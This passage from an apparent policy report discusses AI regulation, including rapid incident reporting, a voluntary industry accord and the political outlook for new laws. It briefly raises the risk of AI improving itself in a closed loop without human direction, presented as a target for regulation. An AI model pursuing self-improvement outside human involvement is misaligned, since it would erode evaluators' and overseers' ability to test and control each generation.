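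| Report incidents quickly | Warns other developers of the same fault | Warns other possible victims |
| Limit self-improvement without people | Gives evaluators time to test each generation | Makes it harder for one group to pull far ahead |

The case for faster reporting is unusually clear. Under a 15-day rule that covered foreign victims, the Australian government could have heard about the Medicare break-in sooner, though such a rule works only after a company notices an incident.

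Limits on AI self-improvement appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Amodei, Casar and Narayanan all think a closed loop in which AI builds better AI is a suitable target for regulation, and Burnham has warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. They would still have to agree on how much human involvement is enough.

Governments could start with such measures before agreeing on a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose steps that governments are unlikely to regret.

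So far, companies have mostly made promises. At the White House on 29 September, they signed a voluntary accord that supports measures similar to embedded evaluators. The US and Chinese governments have also taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But by early December, VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws in response to Amodei's September appeal. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.
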